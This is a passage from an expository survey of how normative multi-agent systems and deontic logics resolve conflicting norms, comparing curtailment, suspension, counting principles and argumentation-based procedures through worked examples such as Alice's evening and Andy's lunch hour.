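All three copies apply at once. Together they cover everything in the original rule except Andy's lunch hour, because an act lies outside the overlap if it fails any one of the health rule's constraints. The copies are partly redundant (two of them keep Andy's colleagues on the floor in the morning), but this is harmless. Keeping only one copy would also end the conflict, but it would remove too much of the original rule. With only the morning ban, for example, the whole staff could leave at noon.

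### Which norm to cut

If the shop's rule prevails, the program has to restrict the health rule to times before 09:00 or from 17:00 onwards. No such time falls between 12:00 and 13:00, so nobody can satisfy the constraints of either copy of the health rule, and the program discards both. Curtailing a norm that lies wholly inside the winning norm is therefore the same as dropping it. Curtailment also removes the losing norm entirely when neither norm has any constraints.

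Curtailment therefore still needs a priority between the norms. Vasconcelos and colleagues set it with policies, each of which names two kinds of norm and a condition under which one takes priority over the other. Policies can express the maxims about both date and authority. If no policy covers a conflict, the program curtails the newer norm, which reverses the usual maxim that later norms prevail. An earlier version always curtailed the prohibition, to leave agents as much choice as possible. That rule would let Andy have his lunch, but it would also let any obligation to pass on a secret override the prohibition on disclosing it.

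In their main scenario, a commander on an aircraft carrier must evacuate aid workers from square (40, 50) of a map, but the weather turns bad and a norm forbids flying helicopters in bad weather. An allied team on land has helicopters that the weather doesn't affect, but it needs intelligence from the commander's drones, which another norm forbids sharing. The program can narrow the flying ban to exempt the commander's flight to (40, 50). Alternatively, the commander can add a permission to share information about that square with one contact in the allied team, and the program will narrow the secrecy norm to exempt only that.

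Either way, the resulting norms don't conflict. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the decision to the commander, which seems wise, since a flight exempted from the ban still faces the same weather. The calculation finds the smallest possible exception but doesn't determine whether to make it.

### Obligations that leave a choice

The method treats a norm as applying to every value of its variables. This suits prohibitions, since a ban on leaving between nine and five covers every minute of that period, but it suits most obligations badly. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments* that an obligation normally requires an agent to do something once, with one of the possible values, and that their assumption limits where the method applies.

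The limit affects the paper's leading example. One norm requires an agent to place a sensor on a grid where *x* is between 10 and 50 and *y* between 5 and 45. Another forbids placing it where *x* is between 5 and 60 and *y* between 15 and 40. The two rectangles overlap, so the program narrows the prohibition to a strip on either side of the required rectangle. But if the agent only has to put the sensor *somewhere* in the required rectangle, it can choose (20, 10), which the prohibition does not cover. In that case the agent can already comply with both norms, and the program removes almost three quarters of the prohibition unnecessarily.

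Cutting the obligation instead would also go wrong. It would leave two strips, one with *y* below 15 and one with *y* above 40, each with its own obligation. An agent with a single sensor would have to place it in both strips, which would create another conflict. To avoid this, the program would have to treat the pieces of an obligation as alternatives.

NoA, short for Normative Agent architecture, is a design for software agents that handles this better. In it, as Kollingbaum and Norman (2003), in *NoA*, describe it, obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict what it does, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. The agent has a stock of ready-made plans, each with a list of its effects. When it acquires an obligation, it finds the plans that would fulfil it and checks each one against its norms. Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, define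 the check. A plan is consistent with the agent's norms if

- no norm forbids the plan itself,
- no norm forbids any of the plan's effects, and
- none of the effects counteracts anything the agent is obliged to achieve.

An obligation is *strongly consistent* if every plan for fulfilling it passes, *weakly consistent* if at least one does, and *inconsistent* if none does. The obligation to place the sensor is weakly consistent, so the agent can use a plan that passes and leave both norms unchanged.

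The norms in their own example are inconsistent. A research institute has a contract to analyze some data for a company without disclosing the data or exceeding a budget. Two online services can do the analysis. The free one requires users to publish their data, and the commercial one costs more than the budget allows, so using either would breach the contract.

A NoA agent keeps both plans, labels them as inconsistent, and considers the labels when it decides what to do, which its designers call informed deliberation. Many designs would filter out both plans at this point, leaving the agent with nothing to do. A NoA agent can instead knowingly break a norm or ask the company to change the contract. Its designers prefer this to trying to prevent conflicts because they think nobody can guarantee that an agent will be free of them, even in simple settings.

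The labels are also useful in the negotiation, since the institute needs only one plan that passes. The company could narrow the ban on disclosure, allow a larger budget, or *widen* the obligation, for instance by accepting a different analysis that some third service can do within the rules. When an obligation leaves a choice, adding options makes it easier to meet, just as narrowing a prohibition makes it easier to obey.

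The check compares each plan with the agent's norms but not with the plans for the agent's other obligations, so two obligations can both be weakly consistent even when the only acceptable plan for each needs the same helicopter at the same time.

### Suspending a norm and bringing it back

To curtail a norm, the agent has to know in advance where the overlap lies. Andy doesn't know when the phone will ring during his hour at the till. For cases like this Joyce uses a looser rule, which goes under the name of curtailment but works like suspension: whenever the phone norm applies and Andy can follow it, he ignores the till norm, and otherwise he serves at the till. Nobody has to calculate an interval, and the till norm returns by itself when the call ends. (Joyce uses the rule to let graph-colouring procedures keep norms they would otherwise drop.)

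Read literally, the rule can set aside far too much. Andy must also give a firm called CompanyCorp information about a joint project, and must not disclose confidential information to employees of other companies. The duty to share applies for as long as the project runs, so if it takes priority, Andy could ignore the secrecy norm for months, even when talking to a competitor. True curtailment would exempt only the project information he gives to CompanyCorp.

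The agent can restore other norms only if it has kept a record. Suppose somebody withdraws the health rule. The shop's rule now exists only as three copies with a gap at Andy's lunch hour, so he may leave the floor at noon without a reason. Restoring the original wording would close the gap, but it would also forbid Andy to see a dentist at 15:00, even if the shop has since given him permission.

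Vasconcelos and colleagues solve this by keeping a history of norms. Whenever a new norm arrives, the program records it along with the norms already in force and the policies for settling conflicts. To remove the health rule, the program restores the norms that were in force before that rule arrived. It then adds the later norms again in their original order, including the permission to see the dentist, and resolves any conflicts that arise.

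When the program curtails a norm, each copy keeps the original norm's dates, regardless of the dates of the norm that prevailed. If the health rule applies only in June and the shop's rule applies all year, the lunchtime gap in the shop's rule also lasts all year, unless somebody removes the health rule from the system at the end of June.

Under the all-or-nothing rule of Oren and colleagues, a dropped norm never comes back, and Alice's evening shows what an agent loses as a result. In a version of the example without the permission to delay, Alice chooses the theatre and the paper and drops the hospital visit and the dinner. At five o'clock her boss cancels the paper. She still goes only to the theatre, because the rule doesn't restore her obligations to visit her mother and have dinner with her friends.

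If Alice has only suspended the other two norms, she can consider them again. They do not come back automatically, since the theatre still conflicts with both. But the hospital and the dinner fit together, so she must choose again, this time between keeping one promise (the theatre) and keeping two (the hospital and the dinner). This works only if the record lists every norm that conflicts with a suspended one. If it listed only the paper as the obstacle to the hospital visit, Alice would try to be at the theatre and the hospital at the same time.

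A cancellation can also apply to the suspended norm itself. Suppose Alice has put off writing the paper until tomorrow to see her mother, and the boss cancels the paper tonight. She has to delete the suspended norm from the record, or she will write the paper tomorrow even though it is no longer needed. An agent that drops norms permanently never makes this mistake.

### What a broken norm leaves behind

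Breaking a norm can create contrary-to-duty obligations, such as duties to apologise and to compensate. Whether Alice owes Bob anything after missing the theatre depends on who set the promise aside.

Vasconcelos and colleagues keep a single list of norms for a whole society of agents, and the program that manages the list can rewrite any of them. In their system, the authority behind a prohibition can fine an agent whose recorded act falls within its scope. After the program has curtailed the shop's rule, Andy's lunch is outside the prohibition, so he has not broken the rule and owes nobody an apology.

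Alice can revise only her own list. Bob has not released her, so for him the promise stands as she made it. The sensible rule seems to be that an agent still owes something if it drops, suspends or narrows someone else's norm on its own initiative. It owes nothing if the issuer agreed to the change or the norm included the exception from the start. A program can easily lose this distinction, because a narrowed norm looks the same whoever narrowed it. The program should therefore keep the original norm and record who agreed to the change.

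The timing of the new duty also matters. If a program creates the duty only when it records a breach, Alice will apologise to Bob after the play but never warn him beforehand, which he would find much more useful. Her duty to warn him has to begin when she decides not to go.

These duties can in turn conflict with Alice's other norms. Suppose she owes Bob the price of his ticket, and her only money is what she put aside for her friends' dinner. Dropping the theatre then puts the dinner at risk too. An agent that ignores such consequences when choosing what to drop may have to choose again almost immediately.

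If Alice was right to visit her mother, there is a good argument against punishing her, because penalising justified breaches gives agents a reason to choose badly. The argument is weaker against making her compensate Bob, who has lost the price of a ticket however good her reason was. An institution can also vary its response. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that monitors what agents do, assesses the type of disobedience, and then selects a response. The institution punishes some disobedience but also logs it as a sign that the rule may need reform. It punishes "trolls" too, but keeps them out of the reform process.

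### The costs of keeping norms alive

Dropping a norm shortens the agent's list of norms, whereas curtailing one can make the list much longer. Suppose a new norm conflicts with six existing ones, each with five constraints, and the new norm is curtailed every time. The first conflict can replace it with five copies, the second can replace each of those with five, and all six can produce 5⁶, or 15,625, copies. If the existing norms are curtailed instead, and the new norm has five constraints, the six become at most thirty. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the worst case is unlikely in practice. They suggest capping the number of copies, or dividing the list by activity so that each part stays small.

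Removing an old norm can take just as long, because the program has to add back everything that came after it. They mention limiting removal to the most recent norms. That would save time, but an issuer who withdrew an old rule could no longer undo its effects.

Olson and colleagues point out that people often add exceptions or change their minds, so an agent also has to keep finding and resolving conflicts quickly. After enough rounds, the shop's manager may not recognise the original rule in the list of fragments that replaced it. Vasconcelos and colleagues admit that the format their program needs makes norms harder to understand, and they use a simpler one in most of their examples.

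A norm can also be narrowed until almost nothing of it is left. The program discards a copy that nobody could ever satisfy, but it keeps any other copy, however narrow. If the shop's rule ended at 12:55 and took priority, the health rule would still require Andy to take his lunch from 12:55 to 13:00. The program would find no conflict, and an agent counting the norms it had kept would include this one.

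## Why drop as few norms as possible, and what counts as few

If Alice still cannot honour all her norms after ranking and narrowing them, she has to drop some. The usual advice is to drop as few as possible. This advice has a weak and a strong form, which can lead to different choices.

In the weak form, Alice may not drop a norm that she could have kept along with the others she keeps. She must keep a *maximal set*, which is a conflict-free set to which no other norm can be added without creating a conflict. In the strong form, she must drop the smallest possible number of norms, so she has to keep a *largest set*. Every largest set is maximal, because adding another norm without conflict would make it larger. But a maximal set can be much smaller than a largest one.

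Before any ranking, Alice's conflict graph has eleven conflict-free sets, counting single norms. Three of them are maximal:

| Alice keeps | Alice drops | Number dropped |
|---|---|---|
| hospital, dinner, permission to delay (b, c, e) | theatre, paper | 2 |
| theatre, paper (a, d) | hospital, dinner, permission | 3 |
| theatre, permission to delay (a, e) | hospital, dinner, paper | 3 |

The weak principle allows all three. It rules out only choices such as visiting her mother, delaying the paper and then not cooking, although she has time to cook. The strong principle allows only the top row. (The sets come from Oren and colleagues, but the calculations below with altered versions of the example are new.)

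The two principles can give very different results. Suppose a hospital requires a nurse to attend a course all day on Saturday, and she has promised nine people small favours on the same day. She has time for all nine favours if she misses the course. The course is a maximal set by itself, so the weak principle permits her to attend it and break all nine promises, while the strong principle requires her to miss it.

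Oren and colleagues use "maximal" in two senses. When they tell the agent to choose the maximal conflict-free set, they mean the one with the most norms, which is called a largest set here. Elsewhere they use the word in the weaker sense.

### Why a norm that fits should stay

The argument for the weak principle is that anyone who drops a norm needs an excuse, and in a conflict the excuse is that following the norm would have meant breaking another. If Alice visits her mother and delays the paper, she has no such excuse for not cooking.

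An early version of the principle appears in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), where the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that logic should allow for moral dilemmas. He scored each possible outcome by the set of imperatives it fulfils. One score beats another only if it contains every imperative in the other and at least one more. On his proposal, something ought to happen if at least one outcome in which it happens fulfils a set of imperatives that no outcome without it fulfils in full.

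For example, Alice can fulfil the norms to go to the theatre and to write the paper together, but only if she goes to the theatre, so she ought to go. By the same reasoning, she ought to visit the hospital, because she can fulfil b, c and e together only if she does. Van Fraassen accepts both conclusions, although Alice can't act on both.

*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan 2000) explains the difficulty this creates for combining obligations. Normally, if you ought to do *p* and ought to do *q*, you ought to do both. In a dilemma this rule would oblige you to do the impossible, so van Fraassen considered combining two obligations only if you can fulfil both. This restricted rule is useful because it lets you draw conclusions from several obligations together. For example, if you ought to honour your father or your mother, and ought not to honour your mother, it follows that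 you ought to honour your father.

But the restricted rule also has absurd results. Suppose Smith ought to open the door and ought not to open it. If he ought to open the door, it seems that he ought to open the door or sing, since opening the door is one way to do that. He can also do that by singing with the door shut, so the restricted rule lets us combine this obligation with the obligation not to open the door. It follows that he ought to leave the door shut and sing, and therefore that he ought to sing. The same argument works for any other act he could do with the door shut.

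Van der Torre and Tan solve this by fixing the order of the steps. One may first combine obligations and then derive weaker ones from the result, but may not combine the weaker ones again. This blocks the argument about Smith and preserves the one about your father. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, object that this requires two different notions of obligation, and note that van der Torre and Tan themselves admit this is strange.

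Van Fraassen wondered whether a logic of ought-statements could handle the problem alone, or whether we would also have to talk directly about the imperatives. Maximal sets are a good reason to talk about the imperatives. Smith has one imperative to open the door and another to leave it shut, and no conflict-free set contains both. Neither imperative alone requires him to sing, so no obligation to sing follows. The absurd result depended on ignoring that "open the door or sing" came from the imperative to open the door, which conflicts with leaving it shut.

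Hansen starts from the imperatives in this way, and holds that when norms conflict, the most we can expect of an agent is to follow a maximal subset of them. Delgrande (2020) also uses maximal subsets, but of conditional rules consistent with the facts, to describe the best possible outcome in a given situation.

### Two verdicts when several sets remain

Alice has three maximal sets, so the weak principle doesn't yet determine what she ought to do. Logicians have two main ways to derive what someone ought to do from several sets.

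The *sceptical* verdict, which Hansen uses for unranked norms, includes whatever all the maximal sets require. No norm belongs to all three of Alice's sets, but each set contains either the theatre or both the hospital visit and the dinner. So she must either go to the theatre or both visit her mother and cook. Hansen calls such a result a "disjunctive solution".

The *credulous* verdict, which was van Fraassen's version, includes whatever at least one maximal set requires. Under it, Alice ought to go to the theatre, visit the hospital, cook dinner and write the paper. Any norm she could honour on its own belongs to some maximal set, so the credulous verdict is more or less the list of norms she started with.

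According to Horty (2002), the terms "credulous" and "sceptical" come from Touretzky and colleagues, and McDermott had earlier called the same two kinds of reasoning "brave" and "cautious". All of them were writing about belief. If you have some evidence that Richard Nixon was a pacifist and some that he wasn't, a credulous reasoner can conclude that there is good reason to believe each. The credulous verdict about Alice is best understood similarly, as a statement of what she has good reason to do, because she couldn't follow it as a set of instructions without being at the theatre and the hospital at the same time.

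The sceptical verdict is more useful for deciding what to do, because Alice can comply with all of it. Hansen shows that it also restores much of traditional deontic logic. In any possible circumstances, the axiom D holds, so the verdict never contains contradictory obligations, and you can combine any two obligations into one. The credulous verdict violates D whenever there is a dilemma, but it is a better guide to whom Alice may have to apologise to.

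Sceptical verdicts still rule out some options. Strasser and colleagues recall a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who felt obliged both to join the fight against Nazi Germany and to stay at home with his ill mother. Under the sceptical verdict, the student should do at least one of these, though the verdict doesn't settle which. Strasser and colleagues consider this result important enough to choose a version of their logic that derives it, even though that version requires more computation than the alternative.

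*Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* (Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, 2010) gives another case. A man has promised each of two friends, John and Peter, an invitation to his birthday party. The two quarrel over almost anything, so he has also promised his girlfriend not to invite them both. He can keep any two of the three promises, which gives three maximal sets of two promises each. Every set requires him to invite at least one friend, so inviting neither would be wrong. The three sets are the same size, so the strong principle requires no more of him than the weak one.

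### The case for counting

The strong principle does give an answer in Alice's case. One argument for the principle is that each dropped norm is likely to leave somebody with a complaint, and fewer complaints are better.

A more exact argument applies to an agent that knows nothing about how much its norms matter. Suppose the agent expects the same amount of harm, *c*, from breaching any one of them, and that the harms add up. Then dropping *k* norms has an expected harm of *kc*, which is lowest when *k* is as small as possible. The argument holds even if the actual harms are very unequal, because the agent can't know in advance which breaches will do the most harm.

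This is a good argument for a clerk who has to cancel some bookings without knowing what they are for. It is much weaker for Alice, who knows that one of her promises is to her sick mother. She would need to believe that any differences in importance between her norms are too small to change the result. Oren and colleagues also judge their methods by how many norms each one keeps, which makes sense only under a similar assumption.

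### One promise or three?

To count norms, we need a way to tell one norm from several. Suppose Bob asked Alice to promise three things: to see the whole play, to keep him company while it is on, and to stay until the end in the seat he bought for her. She can do all three together, but each conflicts with the hospital visit and with the dinner.

Alice now has seven norms. The hospital visit, the dinner and the permission to delay the paper still add up to three, but the theatre duties add up to four when combined with either the paper or the permission. So under the strong principle, she should go to the theatre, although only the wording of a promise has changed.

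Joining norms can also change the count. If the hospital visit and the dinner were a single duty, each of Alice's three maximal sets would contain two norms, and counting would not favour any of them. The natural wording isn't always obvious. If four friends are coming to dinner, Alice may have made one promise to the group or four separate promises.

The weak principle handles the three theatre duties better. Each has the same conflicts as the original promise, so Alice still has the same three options. But other rewordings can change the result. Suppose we treat the birthday invitations as one promise, to invite both John and Peter. The man's maximal sets are now that promise alone and the promise to his girlfriend alone. If he keeps his promise to her, he may invite neither friend, which the original wording did not allow.

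Meheus and colleagues consider this rewording and reject it, because they want to take norms at face value and use the logic to work out what follows. This suggests answering the objection about splitting by counting each norm as its issuer laid it down. The count would then be stable once the issuers had stated their norms, but it would favor issuers who state more of them. Alice's boss could improve the paper's chances by replacing one instruction with a list of ten, and her mother could do the same with the hospital visit, though neither list would give Alice a better reason to comply.

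A better rule would depend on whether the parts of a norm matter separately. Meheus and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, taken from Horty, you ought to visit your parents and notify them of the visit, and likewise for your spouse's parents, but you can't visit both couples. If you split each norm in two and keep as many parts as possible, you will notify both couples and visit one. This is plainly wrong, since there is no point in telling people about a visit you won't make. In the second, your son and daughter are getting married on the same day in different parts of the country, and you ought to attend each wedding and buy each of them a gift. Here you should split the norms, because you can still buy both gifts.

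You owe the gift whether or not you visit, but you owe the notice only if you do. Meheus and colleagues therefore rewrite the duty to notify as a conditional one. By the same reasoning, Alice's three theatre duties look like parts of one promise. If she doesn't go to the theatre at all, Bob is unlikely to complain separately that she left her seat empty.

Oren and colleagues suggest, as future work, representing groups of norms that an agent may have to honour or drop together. Alice could then count the theatre duties as one norm, and she would again keep the hospital visit and the dinner. But somebody has to decide which norms go into each group. A program that merged all norms with the same conflicts would get Alice's original graph wrong. The hospital visit and the dinner each conflict with only the theatre and the paper, so the program would count them as one norm.

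If the program merged only norms from the same issuer, it would keep the hospital visit and the dinner separate, but only because different parties asked for them. If her mother had asked for both, the program would merge them, even though visiting someone in hospital and cooking a meal are separate tasks.

So a fixed rule can stop the count from changing with the wording, but the count may still not measure anything Alice should care about. To choose a good rule, she has to ask what people would lose if she dropped each part, and once she knows that, she hardly needs the count. Counting is most reliable when the norms already come in a standard unit. A clinic that has to cancel some of its ten-minute appointments can sensibly cancel as few as possible, since nobody can gain an advantage by counting one appointment as three.

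### Should a permission count?

Alice's largest set is the largest only because it includes the permission to delay the paper. Without that permission, it contains two norms, the hospital visit and the dinner, which is the same number as the set with the theatre and the paper. The strong principle then doesn't determine which set to keep.

Counting permissions gives even odder results. Suppose the theatre allows Alice to order a drink in the interval and to leave her coat in the cloakroom. This model treats permissions as if they were used, so both conflict with the hospital visit and the dinner. Alice can then keep either four norms (the theatre, the paper, the drink and the coat) or three (the hospital visit, the dinner and the delay). Dropping as few as possible means keeping the four, so Alice would break her promise to her sick mother because of the two permissions.

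Permissions shouldn't count towards the number of norms dropped, because the point of dropping as few norms as possible is to commit as few breaches as possible, and nobody commits a breach by leaving a permission unused. Meheus and colleagues allow for this in their logic. In their example, Yilmaz's religion forbids him to drink alcohol, but his country's laws permit it. They represent the ban as an obligation under one set of norms, and the permission as the statement that not every set of norms forbids him to drink. Both can be true, so Yilmaz doesn't have to drop either.

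Some permissions do not directly concern the agent's choice. Broersen and colleagues describe a kind that limits what an authority can forbid in future, as a constitutional right does. Someone with a constitutional right to attend public meetings keeps that right when they stay at home.

But Alice can't simply delete the permission and forget about it, because it may release her from the obligation to write the paper tonight. She should first work out which obligations still bind her, and then count the ones she would breach. The result depends on whether her superior has the authority to release her:

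| What Alice does | Breaches if the permission releases her | Breaches if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| visits her mother, cooks, delays the paper | 1 | 2 |
| goes to the theatre, writes the paper | 2 | 2 |
| goes to the theatre, delays the paper | 2 | 3 |

If the permission is valid, visiting her mother and cooking is still the best choice, now for the sensible reason that delaying the paper is no longer a breach and she lets down only Bob. If the permission is not valid, the top two options tie, and there was never a real majority for the hospital visit and the dinner.

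The table also shows a problem with the weak principle. Going to the theatre and delaying the paper form a maximal set, so the principle allows Alice to do both even if the superior had no authority to grant the delay. She would then breach the obligation to write the paper even though she had time to fulfil it. Applying the principle only to obligations and prohibitions, after allowing for valid exceptions, also removes this problem.

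### Nine favours and a course

Counting also treats trivial and serious norms alike. The nurse with nine favours to do on Saturday should presumably miss the course if it is a routine refresher. But if she will lose her licence unless she attends, and the favours are things like returning a library book, she should go to the course and break nine promises, even though the count is still nine to one.

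Removing permissions from the list doesn't help, because all ten norms are obligations. A fixed rule about what counts as one norm doesn't help either, because the nine favours are separate promises to separate people.

Counting works better when combined with a ranking. Hansen describes a method by Bernhard Nebel, a computer scientist, that keeps as many norms as possible from the highest rank, then as many as possible from the next rank, and so on. If the course ranks above the favours, the nurse attends it however many favours she has promised. The method also limits the effect of splitting norms, because no number of low-ranking fragments can displace a higher-ranking norm. It needs a ranking in which every norm is above, below or level with every other. For such rankings, its results are always among those of Brewka's procedure, which works down the list and accepts each norm that fits.

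Within a single rank, however, all the problems of counting remain. If Alice ranks Bob and her mother equally, the three theatre duties will still outweigh the hospital visit. The method is also too rigid between ranks. The nurse should probably put her licence ahead of nine library books, but it is less clear that she should put it ahead of promises, however many there are, especially if some people are relying on her for a lift to the hospital.

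## Finding the smallest set of norms to drop

The rule "drop as few norms as possible" has faults, but it is exact, so an agent can use a program to apply it. Oren and colleagues proposed three procedures for doing so. Each starts from the pruned conflict graph, in which a single arrow means that one norm can defeat another and a double arrow means that either can defeat the other. Santos and colleagues describe the aim as choosing which norms to violate so that the agent complies as far as possible with the rest.

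Here again is Alice's graph after pruning:

```
a (theatre) <-----> b (hospital)
     |                  ^
     v                  |
c (cooking) <------ d (paper) <------ e (delay)
```

### Random drop

The crudest procedure picks an arrow at random and drops the norm it points to, along with all that norm's arrows. It repeats this until no arrows remain.

Suppose that norm *q* conflicts with both *p* and *r*, which are compatible with each other, and that each conflict has arrows both ways. The best solution is to drop *q* and keep *p* and *r*. Two of the four arrows point to *q*, so random drop finds this solution half the time. Otherwise it drops *p* or *r* first. The remaining two norms still conflict, so it drops one of them and keeps only one, which brings the average to 1.5 norms kept.

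In half of the bad runs, the program drops *p* because it conflicts with *q*, then drops *q* because it conflicts with *r*. It ends with *r* alone, although the agent could then honour *p* too. Random drop can therefore break even the weak principle that an agent should keep every norm compatible with the others it keeps.

Alice's graph has six arrows, counting the double one as two. Working through every order in which the program could pick them gives these results:

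| Alice keeps | How often |
|---|---|
| theatre, permission to delay | 62.5% |
| hospital, permission to delay | 13.9% |
| hospital, dinner, permission to delay | 11.1% |
| permission to delay only | 9.7% |
| dinner, permission to delay | 2.8% |

The program finds the largest set in only one run out of nine. Almost as often, it drops all of Alice's obligations and keeps only her permission to delay her paper. In those runs it drops the theatre because of the hospital, then the hospital because of the paper, then the paper because of the permission. Along the way it drops the dinner because of either the theatre or the paper.

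A quick repair is to go back over the dropped norms at the end and restore each one that still fits with those kept. The resulting set is always maximal, though not always the largest possible.

Descriptions of the procedure differ on which norm it drops. In the slides, the program drops the norm under attack, and Santos and colleagues likewise say that it drops the one with lower priority. But in the caption of the original chart, which Joyce reprints, it drops "the dominant conflicting norm". That would keep the lower-priority norm in each conflict, so "dominant" is probably a slip for "dominated".

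### The largest conflict-free set

A more careful program searches for the conflict-free set with the most norms, and picks one at random if several are equally large. In Alice's case, it keeps the norms about the hospital and the dinner, and the permission to delay.

This procedure ignores the direction of the arrows. Pruning turns a double arrow into a single one but leaves the two norms connected, so it doesn't change which sets are conflict-free, and Alice didn't need the ranking.

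If nobody has given Alice permission to delay the paper, her four obligations form a ring of conflicts, and the two largest compatible sets are the theatre with the paper and the hospital with the dinner. The program picks one at random, so half the time Alice fails to write the paper, although her boss outranks everyone else involved. If the paper also clashed with a third promise that was compatible with the hospital and the dinner, she would never write it.

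### Norms that answer every attack

The remaining procedure does use the arrows, and it comes from a theory of argument that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung ignored the content of arguments and considered only which argument attacks which. He asked which sets of arguments somebody could reasonably accept together. Oren and colleagues noticed that a conflict graph has the same form, with norms in place of arguments. Van Berkel and Straßer also represent norm conflicts as attacks in their recent calculus.

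Three definitions are enough:

- A set of norms *defends* a norm if, for every attacker of that norm, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if it defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.

Defence makes sense for norms too, because the paper gives Alice a reason to miss the hospital visit only if she is going to write it.

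On Alice's graph, nothing attacks the permission to delay, so it is admissible by itself. No admissible set can contain the paper, because the permission attacks it and nothing attacks the permission. The theatre is also admissible by itself, because its only attacker is the hospital visit, which it attacks in return. The paper attacks the hospital visit too, so an admissible set containing the hospital visit must also contain the permission. The dinner attacks nothing and is attacked by the theatre and the paper, so an admissible set containing it must also contain the hospital visit, which attacks the theatre, and the permission, which attacks the paper.

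Apart from the empty set, this gives five admissible sets: {a}, {e}, {a, e}, {b, e} and {b, c, e}. Only {a, e} and {b, c, e} are not contained in a larger admissible set, so they are the preferred extensions. The theatre and the paper formed a maximal set before pruning, but they can no longer be chosen together.

Oren and colleagues have the agent choose the largest preferred extension, so Alice visits her mother and cooks dinner. Ranking left Bob and her mother level, and her mother wins because the dinner fits with the hospital visit. The decision therefore still depends on counting, with all the problems of deciding what counts as one norm. But counting now chooses only between sets that can answer every attack. (The slides also say that a rational agent may pick any preferred extension at random. Joyce reserves the name for the largest admissible sets, which would exclude {a, e} from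 the start.)

Without the permission, nothing attacks the paper. The paper defeats the hospital visit and the dinner, and the theatre loses its only attacker. The only preferred extension is {a, d}, so Alice goes to the theatre and writes the paper. She doesn't need to toss a coin this time, even though the hospital visit and the dinner are also two norms.

The permission thus reverses what Alice does that evening, so it matters whether the program draws its arrow. According to Santos and colleagues, the program that builds the graph searches for three kinds of conflict: two obligations with incompatible goals, a prohibition and an obligation with the same goal, and a prohibition and a permission with the same goal. An obligation to write a paper and a permission to delay it are none of these. A program that followed this list literally would leave out the arrow between them, and Alice would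 write the paper even though she had permission to delay it.

If no ranking applies and every attack is mutual, each norm defends itself against its attackers. Every conflict-free set is then admissible, and the preferred extensions are exactly the maximal conflict-free sets, so the largest preferred extension is a largest conflict-free set. Argumentation can change the result only when some attacks are one-way.

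### Loops, and ties that remain

Preferred extensions fail badly on a loop of three single arrows. The warehouse worker with three duties at three o'clock on Friday faced such a loop, where the lorry norm overrides the safety talk, the talk overrides the first-aiders' meeting, and the meeting overrides the lorry. Suppose she tries to keep only the lorry norm. The meeting attacks it, and only the talk attacks the meeting, but she can't keep both the talk and the lorry because they conflict. The other two duties have the same problem. Her only preferred extension is the empty set, so she drops all three duties when she could have kept one.

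An odd loop can also force the agent to drop norms outside it. Suppose the worker has also promised to phone a supplier at three, which she could do from the loading bay or the meeting but not during the talk, and the talk outranks the promise. She can't keep the promise either, because only the lorry norm attacks the talk, and no admissible set contains the lorry norm. A loop of four single arrows doesn't cause this problem, since every second norm in it can be kept. An agent in an odd loop could add back whatever norms fit, as with random drop, which would at least get the worker to one of her appointments.

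A single ranking without cycles never causes this trouble. Suppose an admissible set leaves out some norms that it does not attack, and consider one that no other norm in that group outranks. This norm can counter any attack from the rest of the group, and the set already counters any other attacker. The norm also doesn't attack any member of the set, since the set would then attack it in return. It can therefore join the set, which means the original set was not a preferred extension. So with such a ranking, every norm the agent drops is attacked by a norm it keeps. An agent can be left with nothing, like the worker, only when somebody combines several rankings or draws the arrows in some other way.

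Ties are more common. In *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, Criado, Black and Luck describe a program that assigns a university's websites to a slow server or a fast one. Suppose the slow server is overloaded and under maintenance, the page being assigned belongs to an academic, and the whole system's security is compromised. One norm then requires the program to use the fast server, and another permits it to. A general norm reserves the fast server for important pages, and a security norm forbids using either server. Each of the first two norms conflicts with each of the last two. Without a ranking, both pairs are preferred extensions, and they are the same size.

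Criado and colleagues argue that ranking norms in pairs leaves it unclear which subset to keep when several conflicts overlap. They propose ranking whole subsets by how well each coheres with the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. They also record when one norm supports another, as the permission here supports the obligation. A conflict graph has lines only for conflicts, so it shows norms that support each other the same way as unrelated norms.

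The three procedures of Oren and colleagues do not account for intentions. They start with norms that the agent has already adopted, and Santos and colleagues explain adoption as an assumption that the agent will attempt to comply. Oren, Luck and Norman (2008), in *Argumentation for Normative Reasoning*, name intentions and norms as separate influences on behaviour. But the conflict graph represents a promise Alice has arranged her evening around in the same way as one she had forgotten until this morning.

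### An experiment with sixteen norms

Oren and colleagues compared the procedures on random graphs with sixteen norms each. They varied the number of conflicts from none to about 240, generated ten graphs for each number, and recorded how many norms each procedure kept on average. They counted arrows, so two norms that attack each other contributed two conflicts. Sixteen norms have room for 16 × 15 = 240 arrows. (The slides say 241, which must be a slip.)

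All three procedures kept fewer norms as conflicts increased. The largest conflict-free set kept the most, by definition, and preferred extensions kept more than random drop. The procedures gave similar results when there were very few or very many conflicts, since they all keep sixteen norms when there are no arrows and one norm when there are 240.

The experiment shows that defending norms keeps more of them than dropping norms at random. It is less clear how much it shows about choosing well, because it measured the number of norms kept. Preferred extensions are used to respect rank, which sometimes means keeping fewer norms. A program that always kept one order from the boss over two promises to friends would do badly on this test while working as intended.

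Random arrows also need not follow a consistent ranking. If the arrows were independent, a graph with forty of them would contain about three loops like the one that trapped the warehouse worker, whereas a graph pruned with one consistent ranking contains none. The test may therefore have underestimated how many norms preferred extensions keep for an agent whose superiors are in a clear order.

The horizontal scale is also harder to interpret because it counts arrows rather than conflicting pairs. With 120 random arrows, about ninety of the 120 possible pairs of norms conflict, some in one direction and some in both. If every conflict were mutual, 120 arrows would join only sixty pairs, and an agent could keep more norms.

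### Why the exact answer can take too long

With sixteen norms, a program can find the largest set to keep by testing all 65,536 subsets. Each additional norm doubles that number, so sixty norms have more than a billion billion.

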